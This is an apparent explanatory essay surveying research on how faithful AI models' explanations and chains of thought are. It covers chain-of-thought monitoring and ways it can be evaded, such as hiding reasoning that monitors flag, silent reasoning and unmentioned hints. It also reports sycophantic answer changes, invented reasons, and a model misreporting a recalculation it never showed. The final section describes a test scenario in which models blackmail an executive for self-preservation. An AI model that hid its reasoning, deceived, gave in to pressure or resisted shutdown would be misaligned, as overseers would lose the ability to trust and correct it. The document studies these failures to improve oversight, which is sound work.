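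Answers often stayed the same after such changes, but how often depended heavily on the task. This shows that the model could reach the answer without the original text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that the answer did not depend on the written steps, which seems too strong. A model may notice that no military bridge has a limit of 6 tonnes and silently correct the figure, or it may be able to redo the missing steps without writing them. In either case, it could have used the original text the first time.

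Another test is to paraphrase the model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. If it does, even though the meaning is the same, the model was using something in the wording that a reader wouldn't notice. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode information in their reasoning this way.

Newer work suggests that how much a model relies on its written reasoning varies. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models rely more on their written steps, regardless of post-training. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examines reasoning written after a model has committed to an answer, when the text may no longer affect that answer.

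A chain of thought can pass an editing test and still fail a hint test. Suppose a model reads the professor's opinion, builds an argument for C because of it, and then chooses C because of the argument. Changing the argument would change the answer, but the text doesn't mention that the opinion led the model to argue for C. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes a similar distinction between questions about *process*, such as whether a model used a certain theorem, and questions about *influence*, meaning why it gave the answer it did. The written steps may answer questions about process well, but colleagues who ask "why" usually want to know about influence.

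### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The more reasoning a model can do without writing, the less it has to write down. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how much leading models could do when they had to answer immediately, and found that the best could reliably follow information through five or six linked steps.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) examined what makes this ability grow. It tracked how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chains of thought contain. The second skill would help a model keep something out of its chain of thought.

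Silent reasoning improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text. The usual measure of that is perplexity, which comes from the training loss *L* described earlier:

perplexity = exp(*L*/*N*)

where *N* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers try to lower this number in the first stage of training because doing so makes models more capable in general. Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity went with better silent reasoning, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. On that second point, OpenAI had earlier found models surprisingly bad at controlling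 their reasoning, and had called it good news.

The researchers acknowledge that neither measure directly shows whether anyone can catch a model misbehaving. A model that *can* reason silently may still write everything down, as most of the models with the harder hints did. But the researchers conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures.

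One of the architectural changes is already in use. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI built part of its Astra model with "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. Such a model can send a token's numbers through some of the same layers several times before it writes anything, so it can do longer computations without writing out the steps. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which describes a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well its chain of thought can be monitored. The documentation alone doesn't establish that the loops caused the decrease.

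In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise reported in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Experts interviewed for an earlier report, summarised in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal states will replace those that reason in text.

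### What a colleague actually sees

Most of these experiments used the full chain of thought, but the person questioning a model usually sees a summary at most. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left out the reasoning by default in May 2026. Google displayed its models' thinking in a developer console, which people using a finished product would not normally see.

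Someone who reads only a model's answer can miss influences that its reasoning acknowledges. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models had followed a misleading hint. In more than half, the answer didn't acknowledge the hint, though the reasoning often did. When the hint appealed to consistency, for instance, the reasoning acknowledged it but the answer didn't in 72.2% of cases. This pattern was most common in Step-3.5-Flash, at 94.7% of cases, and much less common in Qwen3.5-27B, at 19.6%. In 11.8% of all cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

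Young infers that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation may be that models learn during training to keep their answers short and leave out their working. Either way, a reviewer who reads only the answer won't find out about the hint.

A summary should recover some of what the answer leaves out, but these experiments don't measure how much. The most revealing part of a long chain of thought may be a single clause, such as "they listed the northern road first, so they probably prefer it". A summariser looking for the main argument could easily omit that clause and keep the part about the bridges. It could also leave out hesitation, an abandoned plan or a contradiction between two steps, any of which might have prompted the officer to ask more. He also couldn't repeat the editing tests, because editing the summary wouldn't change the text the model had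 worked from.

### The case for reading it anyway

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere argued for monitoring chains of thought despite these problems. They accepted that the method misses some misbehaviour, as every other known method does, and recommended using it alongside the others. They also asked developers to consider how their decisions might make the reasoning less informative. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that the paper called on developers to report the kind of change critics now see in Astra.

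The argument has experimental support. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues had one model look for particular properties of another's behaviour, sometimes with access to the other's reasoning. Longer reasoning generally made these properties easier to detect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs. These results come from a company that relies on the method, although its later findings about Astra were unflattering to the company. Mayne and colleagues also found that reading a model's chain of thought helps other models predict what it will do.

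This is compatible with the hint experiments, because a chain of thought doesn't have to be complete to be useful. A monitor looking for sabotage only needs the text to contain some sign of it, and a plan that takes many steps is likely to leave one. The officer's problem is harder because he wants to know everything that affected the choice. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for testing the two properties separately.

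He can learn more from what the reasoning mentions than from what it omits. If the model wrote that the order of the list suggested a preference, he can test that by reversing the list. If the reasoning doesn't mention the order, the order may still have had an effect.

Developers who try to improve a model's written reasoning can also make it less reliable as evidence. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning that a monitor flags can teach it to hide the reasoning while continuing the behaviour. The chain of thought would then look more reassuring than before, and the officer could not tell from the text that anything had changed.

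## Testing a model's stated reasons against its behaviour

The officer can test an explanation against the system's behaviour. Suppose his planning system's explanation for choosing the northern road is that the southern bridges are weak. He can use this to predict what it will recommend for a convoy of light trucks, then have it plan that convoy's route and compare. An explanation that correctly describes what drives the choice should make such predictions more accurate. Mayne, Kang and colleagues give the example of a hiring system whose explanation is that it ignores gender. An observer who believes this will expect the same decision when the applicant's gender changes, and anyone who can run the system can check whether the decision stays the same.

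Researchers call the changed version of an input a counterfactual. A model's simulatability is how well an observer can predict its behaviour.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

Observers can often predict a model without any explanation. Someone who has seen the system choose the northern road for one convoy will guess the northern road for a similar one, and will usually be right. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much the explanation improves on that guess. Their measure is the normalized simulatability gain:

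gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose observers who see only the model's original answers correctly predict 80 of 100 new ones, and observers who also see the explanations correctly predict 86. The explanations have removed 6 of the 20 errors, so the gain is 6/20 = 0.30. An improvement from 50 to 56 would be a gain of only 0.12, because there were 50 errors to remove. A gain of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative number means they misled the observers. The measure is unstable when prediction is easy. If observers are right 98 times out of 100 without the explanations, a single changed prediction moves the gain by 0.5.

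The result also depends on which counterfactuals the researchers choose. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill. The explanation could be faithful and still not help with that prediction. Mayne and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by pairing real records that differed in at most two details, such as those of two heart patients who differed only in age.

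### How much explanations helped

One study tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The questions asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or whom a self-driving car should spare. Each model answered one question from each pair and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the other question, with and without the explanation.

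Every model's explanations improved the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This means they corrected between 11.0% and 36.5% of the observers' errors. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Having models reason for longer made little difference.

The gain depended more on the subject. Averaged over all the models, it was 42.8% for questions about diabetes and only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations didn't detectably help or made predictions worse.

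An explanation might help only because it lists sensible considerations, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
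| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were more useful than another model's, even a stronger one's, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. Some of the advantage could come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the Gemma models don't write any and still had an advantage. The researchers also acknowledge that models may simply have learned some facts about their own habits during training. Other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned was presumably what any capable model would have mentioned about the case.

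### When every observer is misled

Explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model.

In one of these cases, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the pedestrians' sexes, so that going straight would kill the women. The car should still have gone straight under the stated principle, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. The explanations never mentioned gender. A preference for sparing women would fit both choices, although two answers aren't enough to establish that GPT-5.2 has one.

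When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the paired question changed the person's education or occupation, but not if it changed their sex, race or age. The data as a whole therefore doesn't support the conclusion that models mainly hide their social biases. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they weighed the most important considerations.

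### Asking a model what would change its answer

Researchers can also have the model write the counterfactual itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did this with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. A model first labels a text, for instance by judging a film review to be negative. It then edits the text as little as possible so that its own label would change. Finally, the researchers give it the edited text to label. They score the model by how often the label really does change:

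flip rate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*f*(*x*ᵢ′) ≠ *f*(*x*ᵢ)]

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's label for the original text, *f*(*x*ᵢ′) is its label for the edited one, and the bracket equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 otherwise.

Larger models did much better, with the flip rate rising by 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Going from 1 billion to 64 billion weights takes six doublings, so the fitted difference over that range is about 70 points. Larger models also concentrated their edits on the words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label.

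The researchers tried to help the model by having it name its key evidence before editing that evidence. The edits became smaller and matched the annotators' evidence better, but they changed the model's label less often. A person comparing the two sets would probably have preferred these edits, even though they were less faithful.

A model can achieve a high flip rate with little knowledge of its own behaviour, because an edit such as changing "a dull film" to "a gripping film" would change almost any reader's verdict. Finding the smallest edit that changes its own verdict takes more self-knowledge. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, cite earlier research in which models asked for a minimal edit tended to make one that was either much larger than necessary or too small to change their answer.

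### Factors that models use and don't mention

Arcuschin and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, by looking for influences on a model's decisions and then checking whether its reasoning mentioned them. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, applications for a job, a loan or a university place. Their method had four steps:

1. A language model reads a few of the applications, but not the decisions, and suggests factors that might matter.
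2. Software writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. Where the two decisions differ, another model checks whether the chain of thought gave the factor as a reason.

The researchers reported a factor only if it had a statistically significant effect and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the changed decisions.

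Two versions of one loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others, and it cited religion in its reasoning for 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

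The other effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. Wherever gender or ethnicity had an effect that the model didn't mention, the effect favoured women or minority applicants. The method also found factors that earlier researchers hadn't looked for. Both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in formal language, and QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a job that didn't require Spanish.

Finding an effect of this size requires tallying many decisions, as it did with the position of the stockings. The effect would barely lower a simulatability score, because an observer unaware of it would still predict most decisions correctly.

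When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain factors, the method found 85% of them. However, it can only find factors that a person or model suggests testing, and an edit may change more than intended. The researchers discarded 42% of the suggested factors for that reason. They also counted a factor as mentioned even if the model dismissed it. Grok 4.1 Fast often called an applicant's background irrelevant, which passes the check even if the background affected the decision.

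Another method starts from something odd that a model has done. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent read models' replies to real users' requests, pick out unexpected behaviour, and edit the requests to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B, for example, had explained a piece of code that contained this line:

`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

The line produces whole numbers from 2 to 11 when *max* is 10 and *min* is 2. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, typically 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the two settings *a* and *b*, Gemma made the error only once in 30 attempts. The arithmetic was the same, so the names evidently misled the model.

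An investigation like this costs one or two dollars and needs no access to the model's weights. The officer's staff could run one on any system they can query.

### What correct predictions can establish

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that tests of this kind measure consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare some of a model's outputs with others. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, since the parts of the model that produce its answers and the parts that produce its explanations might have nothing in common and still agree. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely.

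Claude said that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had reached 95 by combining an estimate with a memorised last digit. An observer who believed the explanation would still correctly predict Claude's answer to any other sum that it gets right. To tell the two methods apart, the observer would have to look inside the model or find sums on which the methods would produce different errors.

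Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, that comes a little closer to the inner workings. It hides different combinations of the input's words to estimate how much each word *j* contributes to an output. This contribution, *φ*ⱼ, is called a Shapley value. They turn it into a share of the total:

*r*ⱼ = *φ*ⱼ / Σᵢ |*φ*ᵢ|

Parcalabescu and Frank calculate these shares once for the answer and once for the explanation, then compare the two sets. If the words "northern road" at the head of the officer's list contributed a lot to the recommendation and almost nothing to the explanation, the two sets would match poorly. They acknowledge that this method, too, measures consistency.

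Karvonen and colleagues largely accept the point. They use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not a description of the model's internal computation. Such a claim can still be very useful. If the planning system's stated preference for strong bridges predicts its choices across hundreds of varied convoys, the officer knows how it behaves on convoys like those, whatever its internal computation. The board at Army Cyber Command needs much the same knowledge to decide what work to give an agent next month.

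However, next month's work may differ from the test cases. Suppose the road with the stronger bridges came first on the list in every test. A preference for strong bridges and a preference for the first road listed would then predict the same choices. The officer could tell the two apart by reversing some of the lists. Behavioural tests like this can rule out only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of.

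A failed prediction seems more conclusive. If GPT-5.2 swerved in the next case, its principle of not taking active measures can't fully explain its choices. But a failure can also have a trivial cause, as Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in their July 2026 position paper.

One such cause is chance. If the officer's system recommends the northern road 73% of the time for a given request, nobody can predict a single run more reliably than that. If observers are right 60% of the time without an explanation, the best possible explanation would produce a gain of (73 − 60)/(100 − 60), or about 33%. Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling by running two models repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, the estimated ceiling was 77.8% and the measured gain was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Chance therefore accounted for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about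 a seventh of Gemma's.

Models are also sensitive to wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change an output, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the factor the researcher meant to test. Karvonen and colleagues guard against small accidental effects by collecting 30 responses to each version of a request. They count an edit as a cause only if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect only if the change is 15 points or less. They also exclude behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a heroine's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. This makes the experiments cleaner, but people working with an AI teammate may also need to ask about decisions that have no clear cause.

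Herrewijnen and colleagues' third complaint is that altered inputs can be unnatural. A model may refuse to answer a garbled text, or may still judge the mood of a review after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. This is a serious problem for tests that delete words, but much less so for Mayne and colleagues' test, which used pairs of real records. Herrewijnen and colleagues deliberately leave simulatability out of their discussion, though chance and wording affect it too.

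### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can train a model to give faithful explanations by running behavioural tests on it and using the results as training data. They can't use a fixed list of faithful explanations, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on how that particular model behaves.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used explanations of a single word. Given a message such as "I hate waking up early", they hid each word in turn and measured how much less likely the model's answer became:

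influence of word *w* = *p*(answer | full text) − *p*(answer | text with *w* hidden)

Researchers trained language models to name the word that most influenced their answers. To test a model, they hid the word it named and checked whether its answer changed. When a model with 13 billion weights judged the mood of short messages, hiding the named word changed its answer 25.5% of the time, up from 14.0% before training. The training also helped on tasks it hadn't included, but the improvement was smaller, at 7.2 percentage points for logical inference and 4.4 for sorting news by topic. Models trained to rewrite the sentence instead of naming a word improved little on new tasks.

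Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, worked with free-form explanations. They inserted a word or an opinion into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. For example, in a story where Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, inserting "secretly" might change the model's answer about Jordan's motive from being helpful to taking credit. The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't, so it gained nothing by mentioning every insertion.

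Training two models with 8 billion weights each raised the correlation between what had affected their answers and what their explanations mentioned from near zero to as much as 0.66. The correlation reached 0.69 on datasets not used in training. Training on random words carried over only weakly to users' opinions, with a correlation of 0.18 in Llama and no clear effect in Qwen.

The researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. These models learned to recognise the influence but still left it out of their explanations, which suggests that detecting an influence and disclosing it are separate skills.

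Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered, and they never updated that record. Some of the improvement in their main result may therefore have come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old record.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answers to a changed question. Where the original reasoning failed, the model rewrote it to admit the influence and then trained on the new version. For planted hints, they scored the result by

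score = √(share of real influences caught × share of non-influences correctly cleared)

Training raised this score by about 35 percentage points. On one set of logic questions, the observer caught 12% of the real influences before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no without mentioning the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to fit the user's view, and answered no. It deferred to the user as much as before, but a reader could now see why it answered no.

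The improvement carried over to new hints and new datasets, but hardly to hints *against* an answer, for which the score rose only from 53% to 57%. For ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about the least instead of the most, separate training improved the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points. It seems much easier to teach a model to report a familiar kind of influence than to explain its decisions in general.

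Karvonen and colleagues used more varied data, drawn from their investigations of real requests, to train models to predict whether a given edit would change the models' own behaviour. The trained models' predictions improved on new investigations, on requests from a different source, and on planted hints, which had not been part of the training. But they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations. In another test, two small models were each trained on data about both models, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. The researchers found no evidence of privileged access.

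Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The accuracy with which a Qwen model with 397 billion weights recognised that a hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but a model with 8 billion weights didn't improve. On the real requests, the new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific forecasts that were often wrong.

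If a stated reason and a behaviour disagree, a developer can also change the behaviour. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B in both directions. They asked it how it handled certain kinds of request, such as those encouraging discrimination, and separately gave it requests of that kind. It would state that it refused them and then comply. The training reduced

*L* = −E[*φ*(stated rule, behaviour)]

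where *φ* is high when the rule fits the behaviour, and E is the average over many pairs.

When the researchers adjusted the stated rules, another model that read them improved from 36% to 92% at predicting refusals of new requests. When they adjusted the model's behaviour instead, its failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones. Either change makes the stated rule a better guide to what the model will do, but doesn't make the rule a good one. As Pres and colleagues point out, a model could truthfully report that it refuses every request containing the word "bomb", which would make it easy to predict but useless to a bomb-disposal team.

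## Cross-examining a model with repeated and altered questions

Most of those tests required researchers and thousands of prepared inputs. An officer who doubts a recommendation is more likely to keep asking questions, as he would with a captain. The behavioural scientist Nick Chater and his co-author Simon Myers think that is a good instinct. In an article for Warwick Business School, they propose "interactive explainability", in which people come to understand an AI system by questioning it over time rather than relying only on an analysis of its internals.

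Their argument starts with people. Nobody can inspect the 100 billion or so neurons in a colleague's brain, and people often make up their reasons without knowing it. Colleagues still understand one another well enough to work together, because they test each other's reasons before relying on them. Chater and Myers recommend testing a model's reasons in five ways:

- ask what it would recommend if an assumption changed, such as the strength of the southern bridges
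- ask it to justify what it wrote or did
- ask related questions and check that the answers fit together
- judge it on a long exchange, not on a single reply
- confront it with apparent contradictions, for instance that it recommended the other road yesterday

Some evidence suggests that people find this kind of exchange useful. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite a review of 34 systems that explain AI outputs. In the review, explanations that adapted to the user through interaction helped people most in making sense of the system, but few systems offered them. Unlike Chater and Myers, however, Afroogh and colleagues conclude that experts should spend their effort on verifying a system's outputs.

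Chater and Myers also warn that a capable system could pass all of these checks and still be unreliable in ways that matter, and that it might be coherent because it is trying to deceive. A more ordinary problem is that questioning works on people partly because they remember, have stable habits and care about being caught out, and a model in a conversation may lack all of these.

### Giving way to pressure

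If the officer tells his planning system that it is wrong about the northern road and the system changes its recommendation, it may have found a mistake, or it may have changed its answer only because he objected.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran and colleagues measured how much weight models give to disagreement. They asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city. Then they told it another model's answer and accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and let it reconsider. They had invented the other model so that they could control both. In half of the conditions, they also hid the first answer from the model by replacing it with "xx".

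When the adviser disagreed, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 39.2% of the time if it could see that answer and 85.0% of the time if it couldn't. To judge whether this was too often, the researchers compared it with Bayes' rule. If a model has confidence *c* in its answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, its new confidence should be

*c*′ = *c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*]

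A model that is 80% confident should therefore fall to about 63% when a 70%-accurate adviser disagrees, and keep its answer. When Gemma's answer was hidden from it and the adviser disagreed, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes, on average. In this example, a fall that much larger would leave the model about 37% confident, and it would switch. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence moved 1.1 times as far as the rule prescribes, which is close to correct. Gemma tended to switch even when a disagreeing adviser was no better than chance, unless its own confidence was above about 77%.

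People can get a model to change its answer with much less. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tried eleven challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", and found that models gave in more often to the more aggressive ones.

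Some of those answers might have changed anyway. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, allowed for this by replaying every conversation with the challenge deleted:

effect = (share of answers that change after the challenge) − (share that change without it)

One study ran about 760,000 replays on eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One set of questions asked whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong. When the user stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than without the challenge. When the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another, the effect was only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, stating the opposite verdict had a smaller effect (13.1 points) than the mild dispute (21.7), and Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers. The rankings of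 ten of the models by susceptibility to each kind of challenge were almost unrelated. Insults changed models' answers less often than civil disputes did.

Models' answers shifted most on questions where their repeated answers had been divided. Under the stated opinion, Claude Sonnet 5's answers shifted by 25.5 points overall, but by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its repeated answers had been most divided. They still shifted by 17.5 points on stories where it had given the same verdict all 21 times. The officer is most likely to press his system on close decisions, where pressing is also most likely to change the answer.

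Huang and Zhang didn't treat any verdict on the stories as correct, so they used arithmetic problems to test whether models gave up right answers or wrong ones. In these problems, the model had to follow two counters through many rounds of updates. Under most of the civil challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new working in 70% to 91% of its replies, up from 15% without a challenge, and around nine in ten of those replies ended with the correct answer. It gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones, but Haiku 4.5, under the stated opinion, gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In one replay, Haiku had correctly worked through 54 rounds, but after the user disagreed, it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a wrong value.

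So the officer learns little from a changed recommendation alone. He learns more if the reply contains new working he can check, such as a bridge rating the system had misread. But the working can also mislead. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a full derivation with one corrupted step, it defended the wrong result against disputes much more than when they gave it only the result.

### Questions that supply the answer

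A leading question such as "You chose the northern road because of the bridges, didn't you?" may work as badly on a model as on a person.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by adapting the experiment with the swapped photographs. Fifteen models each picked the better of two chatbot replies and gave reasons. Wu then told them that they had picked the other reply and asked what made it stronger. DeepSeek-V3 had first preferred reply B for its practical steps and called A vague and unhelpful. When Wu told it "Great, so you preferred Response A", it praised A as focused and clear and criticised B as a confusing tangent.

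Nine of the fifteen models almost never accepted the false premise (1.5% of the time or less), and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. They did much better than the 50 human raters Wu tested with a similar swap, who missed it 91% of the time. But the models could see their earlier words, and some apparently depended on them. When Wu had the models first give only a label, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every swap.

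But when Wu correctly told the models which reply they had chosen and openly pressed them to change their minds, they gave in a median of 91.4% of the time. Forgetting doesn't explain this, because many of the models had just shown that they could tell which reply they had picked.

The form of a question can bias the model's reasons even when nobody is pressing for an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports cases in which a model answered no to both a question and its reverse, changing its arguments to support each answer. If the officer asks whether the northern road is the riskier one, asks in a separate session whether the southern road is, and gets a confident no both times, he can conclude that at least one set of reasons is unsound. The researchers considered whether the wording had merely led the model to recall different facts, but thought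 the evidence favoured the view that it had made up reasons to fit its answer.

### Why consistency proves little

A captain whom the officer catches in a contradiction loses some standing and will be more careful next time, but a model loses nothing that would affect its next answer. It can apologise, write a new explanation and contradict that one too, and a new session won't include the earlier exchange. Developers could penalise contradictions during training, but an officer can't. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, suggest that the software could keep new explanations consistent with old ones, or point out when and why a past explanation appears to conflict with a current decision.

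Software that enforces consistency would make the system easier to work with but would also make consistency weaker evidence. Even without such software, a model may repeat an answer because its earlier one is in the text of the conversation. Gemma never changed an answer it could see when given neutral advice that contained no information. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that six openly available models gave up to 26% more confidence to an answer when the text presented it as their own than when it came from a user. Asking "How sure are you?" may not help either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) concludes that the confidence a model states in words mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer.

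The officer can avoid some of this by starting a new session and presenting the recommendation as somebody else's. Presenting answers as the user's own made the six models' confidence noticeably more accurate.

He also has to allow for chance. If his system recommends the northern road 73% of the time, two separate runs will disagree about 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), even if the system hasn't changed. Asking again in the same conversation doesn't remove the problem. On the longer arithmetic problems, up to about 26% of Haiku 4.5's answers changed when Huang and Zhang simply asked for the answer again. He therefore can't conclude much from a single changed or repeated answer.

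### Running the same decision again

A captain asked to repeat a decision can't start from the same point, because he remembers his first answer and notices any detail that has changed. A model works only from the text it receives, so the officer can send it the same request twenty times in separate sessions without one run affecting another, then change one fact and send it twenty times more. Kumaran and colleagues relied on this to measure a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of the measurement, which they point out is impossible with people.

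This lets the officer make a change instead of asking the system about it. If he asks, "Would you still choose the northern road if the southern bridges were strong?", the system gives a forecast with its earlier recommendation and reasons in its context. The forecast may be wrong, so he should test it, as Kalyvas and colleagues did when they had each model label its own edited text. He can change the bridge ratings in the request and run it again to see what the system recommends.

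Reruns can also expose a cause that nobody in the conversation would have thought to ask about. In one case that Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model invented a file name when it used a piece of software because the application's developer had instructed it to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. In another case, a light comedy turned into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

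The comparison works only if everything else stays the same. The officer needs the same model version, settings and documents, and an application that doesn't carry notes from one session to the next.

### Resampling the reasoning

Researchers can also rerun a decision from partway through. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) cuts a model's chain of thought just before a chosen sentence and has the model continue 100 times. Some continuations contain that sentence's idea and others don't, so the researchers can compare how the two groups end.

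A model often brings a deleted idea back a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep cutting and resampling until the idea stays away, and call the number of attempts its resilience. They then measure the idea's effect on the outcome as

effect = Σₖ *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ)

where *p*ₖ is the probability of outcome *k* when the idea never appears, and *q*ₖ is its probability when the sentence is there. The effect is zero if the idea makes no difference.

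They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant called Alex reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him, and their reasoning may include lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In four models, such sentences were the easiest kind to get rid of and had an effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the outcome, even though anyone reading them would take self-preservation to be the motive. For scale, with two outcomes and natural logarithms, a shift from 50% to 53% gives about 0.002. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence.

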